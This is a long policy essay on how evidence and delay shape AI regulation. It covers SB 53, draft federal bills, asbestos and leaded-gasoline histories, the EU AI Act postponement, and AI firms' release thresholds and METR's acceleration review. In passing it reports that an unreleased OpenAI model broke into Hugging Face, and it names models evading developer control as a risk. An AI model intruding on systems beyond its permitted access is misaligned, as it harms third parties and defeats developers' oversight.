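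The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release reports on their models, and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that they have 15 days to report a safety incident and can be fined for violations.

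Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for singling out large models, but SB 53 does so too. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because covering a harmless model by mistake does less damage under SB 53, where the developer writes some unnecessary reports, than it would under a stricter law. Neither approach addresses small models that turn out to be dangerous. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

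*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the companies say. The report concludes that, one year after the law passed, California still needs to improve how it evaluates models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

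The advocacy group ARI is more critical in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. If this is right, SB 53 only partly solves the problem of selective disclosure. Companies can no longer stay silent, but they still run most of the tests and decide how to describe the results.

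New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A similar bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable" bill (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). An AI bill can therefore face opposition even if it requires only disclosure.

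### The evidence that reaches regulators

US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, which gives companies a chance to share what they know. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used AI models to find the sources each comment cited, then compared different types of commenters.

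Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of commenter except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Much of the research was very new. About 42% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenters. Many organizations also cited their own work. Just 38 organizations, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

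Tran and colleagues think the results conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The study does not establish that conflict, because they did not check whether the companies that called for more evidence were the ones that cited little, or examine how commenters used their sources. A cited website can also contain anything from a news story to a detailed technical report. Trade associations, which often represent companies, cited government and legal sources more than twice as often as individual businesses did.

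The study also left out comments shorter than two pages and any reports attached to comments, and it could not measure whether the evidence influenced regulators. But the results suggest that a regulator should not rely on voluntary comments to learn what AI companies know. The companies have the most information about their own models, but their comments contain relatively little documented evidence.

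### When information becomes a reason to wait

A law that requires only information can take the place of a stricter one. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. This may have postponed stronger protection. But Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so the alternative could easily have been no law, and evidence about AI risks would then have taken longer to emerge.

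New evidence can also lead to delay if nobody has decided what to do with it. SB 53 requires companies to report, but it does not name a finding that would lead California to restrict a model. Legislators could read one worrying report after another and ask for more each time. As with the proposed select committee on AI, it would help to state in advance which findings would lead to which restrictions. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on such a plan, because someone who thinks a dangerous finding is very unlikely gives up little by promising to act on it.

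Voluntary arrangements carry a greater risk of delay. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP, it left room for future regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An accord can start producing evidence sooner than a law can, but it can also make a law seem less urgent. Companies also remain free to stop cooperating when the evidence becomes inconvenient.

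Whether a rule for gathering information delays action too long depends on what legislators would have done without it. If they would have done nothing, the rule helps them decide sooner. If they had enough votes for a restriction that was already justified but adopted a reporting rule instead, the evidence has to be worth the harm that occurs while they collect it.

### Proving an imminent danger in court

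In October 2026, Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Developers would have to publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

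The government would need much stronger grounds to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no federal agency could suspend it on its own.

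The news reports do not make clear how probable the harm would have to be. A judge might accept solid evidence of a 5% chance of disaster, or might require evidence that disaster was more likely than not. The second standard, a probability above 50%, is about ten times the 4.8% threshold for action in the worked example.

The word "imminent" might exclude even a very probable catastrophe if it were a few years away. Waiting to act on a distant danger can be justified if the government will learn more and can still prevent the harm later. But once a developer has released an open-weight model, for example, nobody can recall it, even if the attack it makes possible is two years away. Under a strict reading of the draft, a judge might have to refuse a suspension until it was too late to prevent the harm.

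One reason to make suspensions difficult is that they could be very costly. Another is that a government might use the power against a company it dislikes. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, so the company has a direct interest in limiting that power. Anthropic says its proposed bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

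Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock said the draft gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and weakened the government's emergency power to shut down a model. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit these powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Bullock also thought the draft gave auditors better access to information.

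The blogger thezvi called the draft federal bill unacceptable, but had not had time to read it in full. One of the main complaints was that it would override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. The draft would replace state rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, the last two of which are central to SB 53. If the federal rules were weaker or took effect later, the public could end up with less information, even though the bill is meant to produce it.

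The FRONTIER Act also relies heavily on information. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The new version would override only less strict state laws, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would therefore start collecting evidence about the risk from such systems without first requiring proof that the risk is imminent.

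Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Obernolte still hoped to pass an AI bill from that summer before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would still face a president who prefers to let the companies police themselves.

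## Whether regulators wait too long: past hazards and AI laws

Britain's ban on asbestos took effect in 1999, 101 years after a factory inspector warned that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects 14 such histories, and a second volume followed in 2013. A long delay is excessive only if the expected harm from waiting outweighs the value of further evidence. None of the 14 hazards involved AI, so applying their lessons to AI means extrapolating. The EU's recent decision to postpone part of its AI law is a more direct case.

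The table gives the main dates for two of the best-documented hazards.

| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded gasoline in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898 | 1922 |
| Strong evidence | 1930 (lung scarring), 1955–64 (cancers) | 1965 (contamination), 1979 (harm to children's intelligence) |
| First rules | 1931, narrow and rarely enforced | 1973, followed by a court fight until 1976 |
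| Complete ban or phase-out | 1999 | 1995 |

### Asbestos

Much of the early delay came from a failure to investigate. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg write that the inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos fibers were sharp and had harmed workers who breathed them. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

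When the British government finally surveyed 363 asbestos workers, it found lung scarring in 66% of those who had done the work for at least 20 years and in none of those who had done it for less than four. The government could have begun a survey decades earlier. A survey would have cost little compared with the possible harm, so even an official who thought the danger unlikely had good reason to order one.

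The survey led to the 1931 rules, but these covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed asbestos, who were at greater risk. The authorities brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The government had nominally acted on the evidence, and more evidence would not have fixed the poor enforcement.

By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that can develop after only months of exposure and usually kills within a year of diagnosis. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate, from a study for the campaign group Greenpeace, that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. That is about 1,200 victims for each year of delay. The savings do not account for what users would have paid for other materials.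 Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, so a complete ban in 1965 may have been premature for some products, but it is hard to name a finding that would have justified waiting past 1980.

By 1990, Britain had been trying to control asbestos for almost 60 years, with poor results. Even so, not everyone accepted that a ban was necessary. Murray (1990) maintained in *Asbestos*, a history in a journal of industrial medicine, that the mineral still had valuable uses if people controlled it properly.

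Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and factories became less dusty over time, so companies could always reply that the sick had worked in worse conditions than current employees did. Nobody could show whether the newer conditions were also dangerous for another 20 years, and by then conditions had changed again. AI developers can similarly reply that a finding concerns an older model, and they can do so much sooner because they often replace a model before researchers finish studying it.

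### Leaded gasoline

*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead in gasoline would seriously threaten public health. General Motors, which wanted to use a lead compound to stop engines from knocking, replied that it had considered the question carefully but had no experimental data. About a dozen workers who made the compound then died, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, which lasted less than seven hours.

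Sales stopped while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that its data were incomplete and that longer exposure might reveal harm. It urged the government to pay for further research, which the Public Health Service never carried out. For the next 40 years, General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, conducted and funded all the studies of it.

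An observer in 1930 could have called this delay excessive without knowing that the lead in gasoline would prove harmful. The government had allowed sales to resume on the understanding that research would continue, but no independent scientists were doing any. A ban also probably wouldn't have been very expensive, since engineers already knew that blending alcohol into gasoline prevented knocking.

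In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than people had before industrialization. In 1979 Herbert Needleman linked the lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence. Needleman later co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, so it is partly a participant's account. But *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a health statistics journal, also reports that some experts warned of the danger in the 1920s and that Americans' blood lead fell along with the use of leaded gasoline from 1976.

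The US government began to reduce lead in gasoline in 1973, before Needleman's study. It acted partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that General Motors planned to fit to its cars. The regulation might have come much later if the carmakers had not needed unleaded fuel.

West Germany cut lead in gasoline faster than its neighbors. In 1971 the West German and British governments both decided to reduce it, on scientific advice and without much public pressure. West Germany lowered the limit to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 grams by 1976, postponed this, and did not choose the 0.15 limit until 1981. Needleman and Gee suggest that Britain may have moved slowly because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives. The German rules had little effect on the wider economy, despite predictions that they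 would be expensive.

The German decision does well on the test for excessive deferral. Lead stays in soil for centuries, the measure was affordable, and waiting for better studies would have meant releasing more lead that would be hard to remove. But the decision was early only by comparison, as it came almost 50 years after the first American warning.

### False alarms

These cases don't show how often regulators wait too long, because every case study in the 2001 report was of a hazard that turned out to be real. Suppose a regulator receives 100 early warnings and ignores them all. As in the earlier worked example, a needless measure loses society 1 and a missed hazard loses it 20. If ten warnings are right, ignoring them all loses 200 and acting on them all loses 90. If only three are right, ignoring them all loses 60 and acting on them all loses 97, so waiting is the better policy. But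 a book about the three disasters would still persuade readers that the regulator should have acted, and few people would remember the 97 needless measures it had avoided.

The editors of the 2001 report knew of this problem and asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms and classified them as follows.

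| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a US vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs, and the planting of extra corn because a crop disease was expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed hazards.

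The count of four false alarms includes only cases where regulators had acted and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, the count would rise to 36. The 88 cases are also a list of critics' complaints rather than a random sample of regulations, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules prove needless.

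A rule can also be a mistake when the risk is real, if the rule does more harm than the hazard would have. Critics of precaution say this about restrictions on the insecticide DDT, and they link those restrictions to a resurgence of malaria. They also argue that fear of nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner classify DDT as a real risk, but this does not answer the argument about malaria. Their reply on nuclear power is stronger. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors, largely for financial reasons.

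The US response to swine flu in 1976 is the clearest case of a government acting early and being wrong, because the epidemic it feared never came. That January, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths.

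The decision looks better if we judge it by what officials knew. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3%. Adding the cost of the lawsuits that followed raises this threshold to about 6%. Officials had several reasons to think the chance was higher, including the belief that no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

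Their mistake may have been failing to properly discuss a proposal to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. A member of the advisory committee suggested this, but the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some basis for this, since in 1957 only a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before the main outbreaks. Still, there was a strong case for considering the proposal, because it would have let officials wait for more evidence before giving injections they could not undo.

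Delay can also be a form of excessive caution. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated bacon after animal studies had found harmful effects. The decision was reasonable at the time, but later reviews found irradiation safe for consumers, and many people became ill from contaminated food while regulators hesitated to approve it. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its cost.

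### Causes of delay other than distance

Regulators can be slow even when a hazard feels close, partly because of legal procedure. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, had taken more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. These rules mostly concerned dangers to people already at work, so distance in time probably doesn't explain the delay. Some of the steps, such as checking costs and inviting objections, also produce evidence, so some of the time was useful.

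Elections can discourage prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that US voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to be reelected may therefore postpone preparation even if they don't doubt the danger. The European Environment Agency similarly observes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction come later and are harder to trace.

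Companies can make the case for regulation look weaker than it is. When the US government began to restrict leaded gasoline in 1973, it estimated that the change would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. A full-page newspaper advertisement from the industry compared it to throwing away a million barrels a day, 33 times as much. In Britain, directors of the asbestos company Turner Brothers tried to suppress a study that found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-term workers. Hansen and Tickner add that some companies recruited scientists and media experts in advance to dispute possible hazards, but they do not measure how common this was or how long it delayed any decision.

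Scientists and officials can also set a very high threshold for evidence without pressure from industry. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. In the 1980s, the British government similarly asked a panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm, so evidence that harm was probable would not have been enough for a yes.

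Fear of foreign competition also predates AI. In 1925 a public health official, Emery Hayhurst, privately agreed that lead had no place in the human body but worried that under strict rules the country could not "survive among the nations". He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, so it is hard to know how sincere this worry was.

### The EU postpones its AI rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" AI. This includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or assist the police, and AI that keeps products such as elevators and medical devices safe. The first of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year.

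| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Other parts of the law took effect on schedule, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

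The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar guidance were ready, or 12 months after for AI in products (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). If nothing was ready, they would start anyway on the dates now in the law. Negotiators agreed on a final version on May 7, 2026, and two European Parliament committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

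The text that the Council of the EU adopted attributes the postponement of the rules on high-risk AI to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Standards tell companies in detail how to meet a law's general requirements. Without them, a company that sells hiring software may know that it has to control risks but not which tests will satisfy an inspector. The European Commission had given similar reasons in its proposal, and also warned that the late standards and preparations could slow innovation. Officials did not say they needed more evidence that high-risk AI was dangerous.

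The shortage of standards was a serious problem. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich called the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. But EU governments had caused part of the problem they cited by being slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the law.

Missing standards only partly explain the start date in the final law. Under the Commission's own proposal, the rules for hiring and credit would have started in June 2027 if the Commission had confirmed in December 2026 that the standards were ready. Under the law that passed, the rules start in December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner. A fixed date makes planning easier for companies and prevents slow work on standards from causing further delay, but it rules out an earlier start. Legislators therefore seem to have valued predictability, lower costs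 or both, as well as having standards in place.

Competition probably mattered too, though how much is unclear. The package's stated aims included making Europe more competitive, and it reduced paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that the US government had raised concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president, denied that the EU was backing down and said the aim was to have standards and guidance ready first. Both accounts can be true, since a practical reason for delaying a law is useful to a government under pressure to delay it.

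People who think the law is too strict can also object to the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly postponed these demands without fixing them. If so, companies will face the same excessive burden in 2027. The delay helps only if someone uses it to finish the standards, prepare the authorities or improve the rules.

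To judge whether the 16-month delay to the rules on hiring, credit and policing is too long, we would need to compare the wasted compliance work it avoids with the harm the rules would have prevented in that time. Estimating that harm would require knowing, for example, how many people will lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system that the rules would have corrected. There appears to be no reliable estimate of this, so we can't tell whether the delay is too long.

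The harm could also outlast the 16-month delay. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date has to follow the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although the rules are stricter for systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. An estimate that counts only the months of delay would leave out any harm from those later years.

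A second postponement would be easier to judge. If the standards are still missing in late 2027 and legislators extend the deadline again without a new reason, the delays will look more like procrastination than preparation. The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension.

### A ban that took effect sooner

The same amendment shows that the EU can move faster. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the ban's starting date as December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment entered into force. The high-risk rules for hiring and credit will start a year later.

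A simpler explanation for the difference than psychological distance is that the two measures require different preparation. A company can obey a ban on making fake intimate images without a detailed standard for testing fairness or accuracy. These images also have little legitimate value, while software that screens job applicants can be useful if it works well. Psychological distance is less convincing because both harms can happen now and have identifiable victims. Employers already use AI to screen applicants, and a rejected applicant is identifiable, as is the person shown in a fake image.

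By the test for excessive deferral, there was little reason to delay the ban further. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had cited documented cases of AI-made intimate images, and more evidence of how common they were was unlikely to make a ban undesirable. It is too soon to know how well the ban works. It may be hard to enforce when people can run image generators on their own computers, and an early rule prevents little harm if hardly anyone enforces it, as happened with the asbestos rules of 1931.

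## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

A US company needs no license to release an AI model, so it decides for itself when it has tested the model enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to settle part of this question in advance through if-then commitments in their safety frameworks, which date from 2023. Since 2025 both companies have had to apply these commitments, often when tests could not show whether a model was dangerous.

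### How an if-then commitment works

A company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, ideally before any of its models has it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

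The company then tests each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards it chose beforehand, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way and included a commitment to pause.

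Before it has a finished model to sell, a company can write down a rule for when to stop testing. Once the model is finished, each further week of testing delays revenue and gives rivals time to catch up, and a company with present bias may skip tests that it would have chosen months before. A written rule also makes it harder to repeat a test until the result is favorable.

A company's rule for releasing a model must also cover inconclusive tests. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, and a danger that safeguards would have prevented causes a loss of 20. Suppose also that tests are inconclusive 40% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous, so an inconclusive result leaves the probability at 10%. The expected loss from inconclusive tests is then 0.8 if the company adds safeguards only after tests prove danger, and 0.36 if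 it adds them unless tests rule danger out.

At an initial probability of 2%, these losses are 0.16 and 0.39, and it is better to wait for proof of danger. Whether developers should have to show that a model is safe therefore depends on how likely it seemed to be dangerous before the tests. This question matters more as models improve, because they start to get nearly full marks on existing tests, and developers can then learn little from those tests about how much further the models' abilities go.

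### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon and use it. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established whether the model crossed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied the stricter protections, which included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft.

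OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the system as though it could and activated the corresponding safeguards.

Each company put the burden of proof on showing that its model was safe, but still released it. Filters on weapons questions inconvenience relatively few customers if they turn out to be needless, so it takes little evidence to justify adding them. If the loss from needless safeguards falls from 1 to 0.1 in the example, the threshold for adding them falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. These two cases therefore don't show that a company would accept an expensive delay on equally uncertain evidence.

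In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

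OpenAI had another reason for caution because a different unreleased model had just broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reported that OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

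After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. It then released Astra to the public in September. OpenAI had taken precautions because of the first, inconclusive result, and further evidence confirmed that the model needed them.

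### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Like the small pilot in the two-period example, a staged release lets a company learn from real use while few people can do harm. But the first users may not resemble later ones. Trusted security researchers have little reason to misuse a model, so their not misusing it is weak evidence about what criminals would do with it.

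Holding a model back can also shrink a company's lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

Staging a release does not prevent harm that a model causes before it is released. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a company can use an unreleased model in its own research for months. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei has proposed a law requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally.

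### Acting on expected effects

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in documents for its stock market listing that, based on what it expected to happen, it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of more AI. Such AI could leave people less time to notice and correct problems. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares these documents with the company's earlier statements.

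| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | This has already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
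| November 10 | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Under Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it by making as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

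The word "expect" matters because evidence of faster progress arrives late. If a company needs six months of test results to confirm that its progress has doubled, it will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. A rule based on forecasts avoids this delay, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

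Anthropic had defined the threshold more firmly than what it would do after reaching it. Its policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and test its models more thoroughly. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them on its own. On November 10 the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

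On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The company had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so the threshold decision cannot have caused the original postponement, although it may have influenced the 14-day rule.

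### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own estimate five days before Anthropic's decision. Its staff had spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the main figures, mostly from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

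| Basis for the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between 12 and 2 may mean that the employees overestimated the benefit, or that speeding up individuals' work speeds up the whole research process by less. Either way, such ratings are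 a poor measure of whether the company has met its threshold.

The confidence interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the test scores alone could not settle the question. The nonprofit METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, disagreed with Anthropic's position at the time and concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

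Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

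This argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell which was the reason for any particular redaction. METR took no payment for the work but received free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

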